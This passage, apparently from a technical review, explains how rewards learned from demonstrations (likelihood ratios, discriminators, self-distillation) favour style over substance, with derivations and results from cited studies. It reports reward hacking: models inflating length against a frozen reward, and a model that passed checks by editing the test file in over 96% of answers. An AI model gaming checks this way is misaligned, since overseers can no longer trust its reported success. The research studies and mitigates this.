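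For an explicit reward, a step on a preferred and a rejected answer changes the reward of any other answer by

η · g · ⟨h_other, h_preferred − h_rejected⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. An answer therefore gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it uses.

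For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training answer and one from the answer being scored. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations of the two contexts, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. Let a be the training token and b the scored token, and let p and q be the next-token probabilities in their respective contexts. Then

ρ = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − p(b) − q(a) + Σ p(v) · q(v), summed over all tokens v

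If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and similarity between the contexts raises the reward. If they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as with synonyms. When ρ is negative, a synonym loses more reward the more similar the contexts are. The same terms apply to the rejected answer with the opposite sign, so rewording a rejected answer can raise its reward.

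Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-token answers. After training on preference pairs, an implicit reward is right exactly half the time on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data, because it gives both tokens the same reward. Each training step changes the output layer only for the preferred and rejected tokens, so the logits of all other tokens do not change. An explicit reward can still rank the new tokens correctly if their representations reflect their meanings.

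The assumption of fixed representations is strong, and it did not hold in the experiments, which trained every parameter. The results still went in the predicted direction, most clearly in the agree/disagree experiment.

### The same calculation for demonstrations

Razin and colleagues analysed preference training. Their method extends to SFT, but the extension is a derivation, not a measured result. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines a similar problem in SFT, namely how learning one response to a question changes the probability the model assigns to another response.

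An SFT step on a demonstration y moves the output layer in the direction that raises log π(y). For each token, this direction is the difference between two lists, multiplied by the hidden representation. One list has a 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others, and the other contains the model's predicted probabilities. The reward of another answer ȳ changes by the inner product of its own direction with that of y. Multiplying out gives the same coefficient ρ:

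change in r(ȳ) = η · β · Σ Σ ρ · ⟨h, h′⟩

The sums run over all pairs of one token from ȳ and one from y, and h and h′ are the representations of their contexts. The approximation holds for small steps. Preference training adds a sum for the rejected answer, which is absent here.

Suppose the possible one-word answers to a prompt are "yes", "agree" and one other word, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The context is the same for all three, so p and q are equal and the last term of ρ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A step on the demonstration "yes" then gives:

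| Answer | Calculation | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "agree" | 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 | −0.42 |
| other word | 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.38 | −0.32 |

When the demonstrated answer is "yes", the reward for "agree" falls, although it also expresses agreement. It falls further than the reward for the other word, which might be "no". Probabilities must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely makes every alternative less likely, and the log probability drops most for the alternative that was most likely to begin with, here "agree".

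As a result, if two answers are both absent from the demonstrations, the one to which the base model assigned the higher probability gets the lower reward, assuming fixed representations, one-word answers and small training steps. Preference training would have given both the same reward. A good base model usually assigns a sensible paraphrase a higher probability than a wrong answer, so the likelihood ratio would rank the wrong answer above the paraphrase. The fine-tuned model's probabilities would still rank them correctly, because training narrows the gap between them without reversing it.

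Varied demonstrations help the reward favour agreement in more than one wording. If 60% of the demonstrators write "yes" and 40% write "agree", the average ρ is +0.06 for each of these words and −0.24 for the remaining word. The reward still penalises a third way of agreeing that no demonstrator used.

Real fine-tuning also changes the hidden representations, so training on "yes" could also raise the reward for "agree". Longer answers share many common words with the demonstrations, and each match adds a positive ρ. The calculation therefore shows how SFT could penalise a paraphrase, but not how often it does.

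### Changing the substance and keeping the style

RM-Bench, the benchmark with the Schrödinger's cat example, tests for substance. Liu and colleagues used it to compare implicit and explicit rewards learned from the same preference data. Each model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 60,000 pairs from one of four datasets.

| Preference data | Reward | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
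|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| StackExchange | Implicit | 79.5% | 63.0% | 37.2% |
| StackExchange | Explicit | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Nectar | Implicit | 86.7% | 64.3% | 25.4% |
| Nectar | Explicit | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Implicit | 82.8% | 60.2% | 29.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Explicit | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

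When both answers had the same style, the implicit reward was more accurate on all four datasets. This is consistent with the results on paraphrases, because a reward can give a low score to an error in a familiar kind of sentence and still fail to give a high score to a correct answer in unfamiliar words. But an accuracy of 60 to 64% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the success came from chat and safety questions. In mathematics and code, the implicit rewards averaged between 50 and 54% across the three kinds of comparison.

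Style had a larger effect than substance in most cases. With Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 29.5% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. With HH-RLHF data, the same change raised it from 53.6% to 69.6%, so this reward gave higher scores to short, plain answers. Both rewards used the same formula, so the direction of the style bias came from the data.

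When Liu and colleagues scored answers by the DPO models' log probabilities alone, without the reference model, average accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points and fell below that of the explicit rewards. They suggest that the implicit rewards' advantage comes from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that the reference model made little difference, but they had trained their model without one, whereas Liu and colleagues removed it only for scoring.

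The choice of reference model also limits what we can learn about demonstrations from these results. The model had already been through SFT, so these rewards leave out the habits it had learned from demonstrations.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) applies RM-Bench to generative reward models, which judge answers by writing out an evaluation. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between a reward's accuracy on RM-Bench and the performance of models trained with that reward, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The evidence for the correlation is weak (p = 0.07) because the comparison used only four preference datasets.

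Implicit rewards do less well when the prompt asks for a particular style. On *RMGAP*, which matches answers in different styles to prompts that call for them, the implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4%, compared with 62.7% for an explicit reward model from the same family.

### Pairs of models that differ only by SFT

All the implicit rewards in these tests came from preference training. Nobody seems to have published a style-controlled test of the likelihood ratio between a base model and the same model after SFT. Such a test would need no new training. The reference model that Liu and colleagues used is an SFT model, so its ratio to its base model could score the same answers.

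The closest evidence comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models to judge answers to legal questions, mainly on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. A good answer had to rely on the passages supplied with the question, or decline to answer if the passages were insufficient. Some pairs of answers differed almost only in substance, such as two versions of a sentence that name different Acts as the source of cyberstalking offences. The researchers found SFT on their preference data consistently less effective than DPO.

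That would be expected if rejected answers help a model learn which differences matter. But Franzone and colleagues scored answers by log probability without subtracting a reference model's log probability. On their legal benchmark, they divided by length to correct for the resulting bias towards short answers. This does not remove the base model's bias towards certain wordings, which a reference model would largely cancel. Since the DPO models on RM-Bench lost 6 to 14 points without their reference, SFT might have scored better with a true likelihood ratio.

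## Rewards trained to separate demonstrations from model output

SFT never shows a model a bad answer, so some researchers add a comparison by training a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own output. This classifier estimates the probability that a text is a demonstration, and they use its score as a reward. In theory, the score estimates the same quantity as a likelihood ratio, so it also rewards style. In practice, discriminators often rely on clues to who wrote a text, and researchers have had the most success when they limited which clues the discriminator could use.

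### The same ratio by another route

Suppose a discriminator D trains on equal numbers of texts from two sources, which write a text y with probabilities p(y) and q(y). Training maximises

(average of log D over texts from the first source) + (average of log(1 − D) over texts from the second)

Each text y contributes p(y) · log D(y) + q(y) · log(1 − D(y)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

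D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

A classifier's logit is log(D/(1 − D)), the number it computes before converting to a probability. Here the logit equals log(p(y)/q(y)). *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses this logit as a reward for language models. If p is the fine-tuned model and q is the base model, the logit is the likelihood-ratio reward with β set to 1.

In the US capital example, the fine-tuned model opens with "Certainly" 60% of the time and the base model 20%. Given only that opening, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% that the response came from the fine-tuned model. Its logit is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, the same reward as before.

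Developers can also use the demonstrations as the positive examples. The logit then estimates how much more often the demonstrators would write a text than the model would. SFT estimates this ratio by first fitting a model to the demonstrations, while a discriminator estimates it directly.

A trained discriminator can track intent less well than the ideal one. Suppose every demonstration ends with a full stop and the model's outputs never do. The discriminator can then label every text correctly from its last character. As its confidence grows, the training loss approaches zero, leaving almost no gradient for learning whether the answers are true. SFT has less of this problem because the model is trained to predict every token.

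### Learning the author instead of the quality

Sun and van der Schaar warned in 2024 that because the demonstrators are usually people or a stronger model, a discriminator may learn their verbs and formatting instead of the qualities that developers want. The worry is realistic because classifiers can easily identify the source of model-written text. Sun and van der Schaar proposed replacing the demonstrations with samples from the SFT model, so that the positive and negative examples come from two versions of the same model.

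They tested this on prompts about harmlessness, with GPT-2 as the base model and 25,600 demonstrations by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used best-of-N to choose a response from the SFT model. A public reward model for harmlessness then compared this response with one generated without random sampling. They also tested the log-likelihood ratio itself and a reward model trained on human preferences. The win rates were:

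| Reward | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, SFT samples against base samples | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Discriminator, demonstrations against base samples | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Discriminator, demonstrations against SFT samples | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 62.6% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Human preferences | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

Choosing from more candidates made the results worse when the positives were demonstrations, but better when they were SFT samples. The likelihood ratio did about as well as the discriminator that estimates it, which fits the theory. The ratio needs more memory, because both language models must be loaded to score a response.

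An identity helps explain the large differences between the discriminators:

log(p_demo/p_base) = log(p_demo/p_SFT) + log(p_SFT/p_base)

The left side is the ideal reward for separating demonstrations from base samples. The first term on the right captures what SFT failed to imitate, and the second is the likelihood ratio. GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4, so it probably failed to imitate much in the demonstrations. The discriminator that estimated only the first term did worst, and the likelihood ratio worked well alone but poorly when that term was added.

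The remedy therefore removes clues that SFT could not copy but leaves the style that it did copy. If GPT-4 often opens with a certain phrase and the SFT model has learned to do the same, the phrase still separates SFT samples from base samples and earns a reward. This may have done little harm in the experiment because all the candidates came from the SFT model and most probably shared its style. Sun and van der Schaar did not test the reward on honest answers in someone else's style, which would be harder.

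The likelihood-ratio result is still some of the most direct evidence that a ratio learned from demonstrations can select for something the demonstrators wanted. But the measure of harmlessness was rough. Responses selected from 50 candidates using the ratio averaged 2.38, compared with 1.79 for the SFT model and 1.70 for GPT-4's demonstrations. Since GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-4, the measure probably captures only part of what makes an answer good.

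The experiment on helpfulness prompts used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and GPT-4 compared the responses. Responses selected by the discriminator trained on SFT samples beat the SFT model's responses in 93% of cases and lost in 3%. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so responses that resembled its style may have had an advantage.

### Adding wrong answers in the demonstrators' style

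Another remedy is to change the labels so that authorship no longer predicts them. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for worked solutions to problems in mathematics, medicine and science. Their positive examples include the demonstrations and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. Their negative examples include the model's other solutions and copies of the demonstrations with errors added, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

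Both classes then contain text by both authors. The damaged copies also supply what demonstrations lack, which is wrong answers in the demonstrators' style. Fanconi and colleagues measured the effect on school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training labels | Correlation of reward with correctness | Correct solution scores higher than wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Author only | 0.18 | 62% |
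| Agreement with the demonstration's answer | 0.47 | 77% |
| Agreement, plus damaged demonstrations | 0.54 | up to 85% |

The last column gives the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one. With labels based only on authorship, the reward correlated more strongly with the solution's format (0.28) than with its correctness. With agreement and damaged demonstrations, the correlation with format fell to 0.11.

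They also tested whether the reward could locate an error. They took correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. For three reward models, this drop was within one token of the change in 48%, 66% and 62% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. This is much stronger evidence than the single example of Eliza's overtime pay. However, the reward models had trained on very similar changes, so the test doesn't show that they would find an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

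The method needs answers that a program can compare. Two solutions to a mathematics problem agree if they end in the same number, but there is no equally simple test for whether two replies to a grieving friend agree.

### Reducing each response to eight numbers

When answers are hard to compare, developers can instead limit the information that the discriminator receives. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with a method called PARED. It describes each response with eight numbers:

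- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a 27-billion-parameter language model
- the shares of five topics, estimated from the words in the response
- the length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D. Each term has its own weight, so researchers can inspect what the reward depends on.

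If a discriminator receives only a description of a response's substance, it estimates the reward for that substance directly from samples, without adding up the probabilities of every possible wording. An opening such as "Certainly" doesn't affect the reward unless it changes one of the eight numbers in the description. The drawback is that a quality the developers forgot to describe doesn't affect the reward either.

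Two of the eight numbers are already judgements of quality, because another model scores how helpful and harmless each response is. The demonstrations determine how much those scores should count, but PARED doesn't have to learn what helpfulness is from the demonstrations alone.

Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and trained a separate discriminator for each audience. They first tested how well each discriminator could tell demonstrations from the responses of GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model. The AUC, which is the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random model response, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

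They then used the scores to choose the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each choice with another response picked at random from the same 16. Excluding ties, the chosen response won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children, or 58.2% overall. For adults, the 95% confidence interval included 50%.

Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were often too similar for selection to help much. Another reason is that telling two authors apart is a different task from ranking one author's responses. If every GPT-5.1 response is longer than every GPT-OSS-20B response, length alone gives an AUC of 1, but GPT-OSS-20B's longest response may not be its best.

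One of their control experiments supports this explanation. GPT-5.1 wrote both classes of response, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and the other with neutral instructions. AUC fell to 0.676, from 0.875 for the two audiences together in the original test. Much of the original separation therefore depended on which model wrote the response, even though the discriminator never received the text. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, since GPT-5.1 may be more helpful than GPT-OSS-20B even with neutral instructions.

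### How long answers outscored the demonstrations

The reward's weakness became clearer when Wiliński and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through SFT on the demonstrations. They first kept the discriminator's weights frozen. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. AUC fell to 0.076, which means the model's responses nearly always scored higher than the demonstrations they were supposed to imitate.

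This happened because the discriminators gave positive weights to length and to its square. For adults, these two terms alone add about 2.4 to the logit when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, which multiplies the odds of the label "demonstration" by about 11. Other terms combine length with the remaining features, so this isn't the whole effect of length.

A perfectly estimated ratio can have the same flaw. Suppose demonstrations average 532 tokens and the model's responses average 332, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200. The log ratio for a response of n tokens is then (n − 432)/200. A demonstration of average length scores 0.5, while a response of 1,480 tokens scores 5.2, although the demonstrators would almost never write one that long. It scores highly because the original model would be even less likely to write it. A likelihood ratio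 between an SFT model and its base model is also a frozen reward, so strong optimisation could exploit it in the same way.

Refitting the discriminator during training can correct this. If the model's average length in the example rises to 732 tokens, a refitted discriminator gives (632 − n)/200, so longer responses lose reward. Throughout training, Wiliński and colleagues refitted theirs on a mixture of the original data and recent responses. The average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and AUC stayed near 0.54.

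They also repeated the training without length as a feature. The judge compared each trained model with the original Qwen model, before SFT:

| Features | Discriminator | Win rate, starting after SFT | Win rate, starting from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Frozen | 58.1% | 67.0% |
| Eight, with length | Refitted | 85.8% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | Frozen | 83.7% | 83.2% |
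| Seven, without length | Refitted | 84.6% | 84.6% |

SFT alone had a win rate of 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward with length undid much of what SFT had achieved. Without the length feature, refitting made little difference. Most of its benefit in this experiment came from controlling one bad feature, which the researchers could have removed in advance. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows which feature will cause problems, but it can help only with features that the discriminator receives. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and stabilise their shared blind spots.

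The contribution of the demonstrations is less clear. Wiliński and colleagues also trained models without a discriminator, to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When training started after SFT, this gave the Qwen model a win rate of 73.8%, compared with 85.8% for PARED, which learns the weights from demonstrations. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the simple average did better, with 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED.

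After SFT, the Qwen model's win rate rose during training with the refitted reward, even though its output moved further from the demonstrations overall. The distance between the two sets of features grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The reward may have improved the features that mattered to the judge while others drifted.

Language models wrote all the demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how PARED would handle demonstrations written by people. A single judge model decided every comparison, and it may have preferred some styles or lengths. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

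### Leaving correctness to a separate check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. The discriminator then only has to reward the qualities that the check misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two by multiplication:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

A wrong answer gets no reward, however closely it resembles a demonstration. In the earlier example, a harmful answer in the demonstrators' manner scored 2 and a plain honest one scored 1. Multiplying by a reliable check for honesty, if one existed, would prevent this reversal. Using the probability D also keeps the reward for style below 1. A log ratio of 1.10 gives a D of 0.75, and one of 5.2 gives only 0.99.

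Damani and colleagues explain that they did not multiply the check by the log ratio itself because the model would then lose reward by being right more often. Averaged over the model's own answers, the ideal log ratio is minus a KL divergence, so the average is negative whenever the model differs from the demonstrators. If the average is −0.5, a model that passes the check half the time earns −0.25, and one that passes 80% of the time earns −0.40.

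The first task was to repair Python programs, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 22,000 examples of human repairs. Training on the check alone improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those in human repairs. One program used the wrong operator for powers and stored the empty result of a sort command instead of the sorted list. The SFT model corrected only the operator, while the model trained with the combined reward corrected both errors and left most of the program unchanged.

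When Damani and colleagues used the discriminator without the check, the model learned to make small changes but did not become more accurate. They conclude that the style of an edit is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because every example shows the size of a change but not why it works. This is strong evidence that a reward learned by recognising demonstrations can miss their main purpose. But the discriminator did learn part of the intent, since programmers usually want a repair to be small enough that they still recognise their own code.

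A discriminator that reasons about answers might learn more about correctness. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a critic that reasons before deciding whether an answer came from the expert or the model. The model earns a reward when the critic attributes its answer to the expert. According to Damani and colleagues, this method performs strongly without a task-specific check.

Damani and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories, with a judge model in place of the correctness check. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They then gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. Training became more stable, and the story-writing model earned a higher reward from the judge.

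With these descriptions, the combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. More than half of these stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Matching the demonstrators' habits was useful here because readers want variety in a collection of stories.

In their last task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also pass the check by editing the test file. Another model had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them used this cheat. After training on the check alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With the combined reward, the rate was about 1%, and accuracy on the real task rose from 20% to 60%.

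Cheating rose briefly early in this training, then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once the model cheated often, the discriminator began using cheating to identify model output. An ideal discriminator would do this only while the model cheated more often than the demonstrators, who cheated in 10% of their answers. If the model cheated in 50% of its answers, the log ratio for cheating would be ln(0.10/0.50) = −1.6, but at a rate of 1% it would be ln(0.10/0.01) = +2.3. The ideal reward would therefore have encouraged some cheating at the low rate the model reached. Cheating almost disappeared partly because the trained discriminator or the training process departed from the theory.

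## Training a model on the reward

*Beyond Imitation* (Li et al.) is the most direct test of a likelihood ratio as a training reward. Its trained models had win rates of 55 to 67% against the SFT models they started from, with GPT-4o as the judge. Newer methods put a demonstration in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on it first. They have improved accuracy on problems with known answers, although the training signal is several times stronger at words such as "therefore" than at mathematical ones.

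### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues call their method Dense-Path REINFORCE. They first fine-tuned a base model on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public collection of prompts with answers by language models. They saved a copy halfway through and froze both versions. Another copy of the SFT model then wrote answers to the same prompts, and each token earned

log π_SFT(token | text so far) − log π_half(token | text so far)

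REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted each token's probability according to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. If three tokens earn 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, these sums are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token becomes more likely despite its own negative reward, because the 0.4 earned by the third token makes its sum positive.

They compared the method with two others that use only demonstrations. SPIN trains the model to prefer each demonstration to an answer that the model wrote itself, and repeats this as the model improves. GSIL also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers, but derives its loss from imitation learning. A further variant used the same likelihood-ratio reward but paid it as a single sum at the end of the answer. The table gives win rates over the SFT model on three sets of prompts (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and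 LIMA), with ties counted as half a win:

| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Single sum | Dense-Path REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.2, 53.3, 53.0 | 58.1, 56.7, 61.0 | 57.9, 60.3, 60.8 | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5, 51.4, 57.5 | 56.2, 53.3, 56.2 | 55.9, 54.6, 54.0 | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3, 55.0, 53.0 | 59.2, 54.8, 54.0 | 46.6, 49.8, 47.3 | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 |
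| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6, 54.7, 58.7 | 60.3, 57.1, 60.8 | 65.6, 58.0, 64.5 | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE had the highest win rate in all twelve comparisons, though some of its leads were only about one point. With Mistral, giving the same total reward token by token instead of all at once raised the win rate by 11 to 14 points, so a poor result could come from the training procedure rather than a bad reward.

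Removing the reference model lowered win rates much more. With log π_SFT alone as the reward, LLaMA's win rates fell to 49.8, 46.4 and 46.0%, and the other three models scored between 40 and 51%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the bias of raw log probabilities towards short answers.

Another of their ablations is harder to reconcile with the theory. When they added the value terms V back to log π_SFT, LLaMA's win rates were 58.8, 59.3 and 59.7%. By their proof, these terms cancel over a whole answer and leave the expected training update unchanged, so this variant should have done no better than log π_SFT alone. One possible reason for the gap is that the proof assumes V is zero at the end of an answer, which need not be true of the V computed from a real model's logits.

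### What a halfway reference leaves out

The halfway reference would remove much of the reward for style if models picked up style early and substance late. Suppose the probability of opening with "Certainly" rises from 0.2 to 0.55 in the first half of training and to 0.6 in the second, while the probability of the correct city rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and then to 0.9. The rewards are:

| Reference | "Certainly" | Correct city |
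|---|---|---|
| Base model | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 | ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 |
| Halfway checkpoint | ln(0.6/0.55) = 0.09 | ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 |

The reward is higher for the correct city than for the opening when the halfway checkpoint is the reference. If the model learned the city before the opening, changing the reference to this checkpoint would have the opposite effect.

Li and colleagues did not test which happens. They tried references from different points in SFT and found the highest win rates near the middle. They argue that an early checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy, while a late one is so similar to the SFT model that little reward remains. The same curve could also appear if the reference cancels style learned early in SFT. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add a meaningless prefix to most of the demonstrations and measure its reward under each reference.

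The halfway checkpoint may also introduce a new bias. If SFT made a single pass over the data, the SFT model was trained on the demonstrations for all 100,000 prompts, while the reference model was trained on only half of them. For the other half, the reward could partly reflect how well the SFT model memorized a particular demonstration, including its wording.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that the reward for stock phrases depends on the reference model, whose probability is the denominator of the ratio. When a student model learns from a teacher, the usual token reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Replacing the student with the teacher's base model generally lowered the reward for phrases such as "There", "Since" and "The variable". The comparison used fixed example texts, so it doesn't show how a trained model's style would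 change.

### What GPT-4o's preferences can show

Judge models can favour answers for being long or heavily formatted, which is why Lin, Seto and colleagues corrected for length when they compared implicit and explicit rewards. Li and colleagues report neither response lengths nor a correction for them, so their win rates could include a gain from length alone. Readers can't tell from the published figures how large any such gain is.

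The reward gives a reason to suspect such a gain. Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, so the average reward at each token is initially the KL divergence between the SFT model and the halfway checkpoint, which is never negative. A longer answer therefore earns at least as much on average, whether or not the extra text is useful. Subtracting the reference removes the penalty on length but may replace it with a small bonus. Li and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty to only 0.00001, so it would do little to stop the model drifting towards longer answers.

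The ablation without a reference is harder to interpret because one reward favours short answers and the other may favour long ones. A judge biased towards length would prefer the second reward's answers even if the substance were the same. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have been biased towards the demonstrators' style, because Open-Orca follows an approach that trained on explanations from GPT-4, a related model. Comparing only answers of similar length, with a judge from another developer, would address both concerns.

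Some evidence for rewards learned from demonstrations doesn't depend on a judge. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, a different group, Li and colleagues, alternated between learning a reward and training the model on it. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of benchmarks with known answers, rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. The gain is small, but longer or more courteous answers alone would not produce it.

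The same group also trained models on only the preferred answers from a preference dataset. On test pairs, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected answers, while the models trained with a learned reward gave higher probability to the preferred ones. However, the group compared log probabilities without subtracting a reference, so differences in length could have influenced both results.

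### Putting the demonstration in the prompt

In self-distillation, one model plays two parts. It answers a prompt x without help, and then the same model, with a demonstration c added to its prompt, computes how likely it finds each token of that answer. The reward is

r(y, x, c) = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

Shenfeld and colleagues derive this from the usual KL-penalized objective by treating the model that sees the demonstration as the optimal model and the current model as the reference.

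This reward is harder to exploit than a frozen one because its denominator changes as the model learns. Suppose the model opens with "Certainly" 20% of the time without a demonstration and 60% of the time with one. The reward for the word is initially ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. It falls to zero when the rate without a demonstration reaches 60%, and to ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 if that rate rises to 80%. The model is therefore rewarded for copying a habit but not for exaggerating it. This protection is weaker when training also updates the copy that sees the demonstration, as it did in most of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

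One of their experiments shows the difference between copying an answer's form and learning its content. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical demonstrations that contained no worked reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT made the model's answers shorter, like the demonstrations, and less accurate. Self-distillation kept most of the length and improved accuracy. A language model also graded these answers, but it had a reference answer for each question and instructions to ignore style and verbosity.

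In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Self-distillation scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid. SFT scored 80% on both. A reward for wording alone could not explain the correct answers to indirect questions.

But the trained models did pick up some wording from the copy with the demonstration. They sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text, because that copy tended to begin that way. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely removed such phrases without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't remove habits that run through the whole answer.

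Self-distillation also needs a model that can learn well from its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, but a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

### Tasks with an answer key

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used the model's own correct solutions as demonstrations and compared this method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. On science and tool-use tasks, self-distillation reached 70.2% accuracy and GRPO reached 66.6%. Self-distillation's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, so longer answers cannot explain the gain.

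Training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with error messages added to the prompt, raised its accuracy on contest problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On Arena-Hard-v2, where a judge model scores answers to other kinds of request, the same model's score fell from 14.0 to 12.3 on hard prompts and from 13.7 to 11.1 on creative writing. GRPO caused slightly larger drops. These results show that a large gain in correctness on one task can come with lower scores from a judge on others. They don't directly check the judge, because its scores and the programming tests measured different tasks.

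For competition mathematics, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used worked solutions by a stronger model as demonstrations. Average accuracy on three competitions was:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

SFT lowered accuracy at every model size. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' concise style. The models learned to write less and lost some of the reasoning they needed. Self-distillation avoided this loss, but only the smallest model improved by more than two points.

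These results are weaker evidence for the likelihood ratio than they appear. Maximising the reward above is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tokens the unaided model would choose. Zhao and colleagues got their best results with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the tokens the model would choose after seeing the demonstration. On one competition, forward KL raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps and 41.1% after 100. Reverse KL gave 37.5% after 50 steps and 35.0% after 100. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forward KL worked best. The demonstration therefore provides useful information, but using the log ratio as a reward may not be the best way to extract it.

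### How much of the signal falls on style

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the solution changed the model's next-token probabilities at different kinds of word. Their style words included "wait", "perhaps", "therefore" and "alternatively", and their mathematics group contained numbers, operators and terms such as "equation". When both copies of the model used the same direct answering mode, the average KL divergence per token was:

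| Model size | Style words | Mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.68 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 0.61 | 0.06 | 10 |
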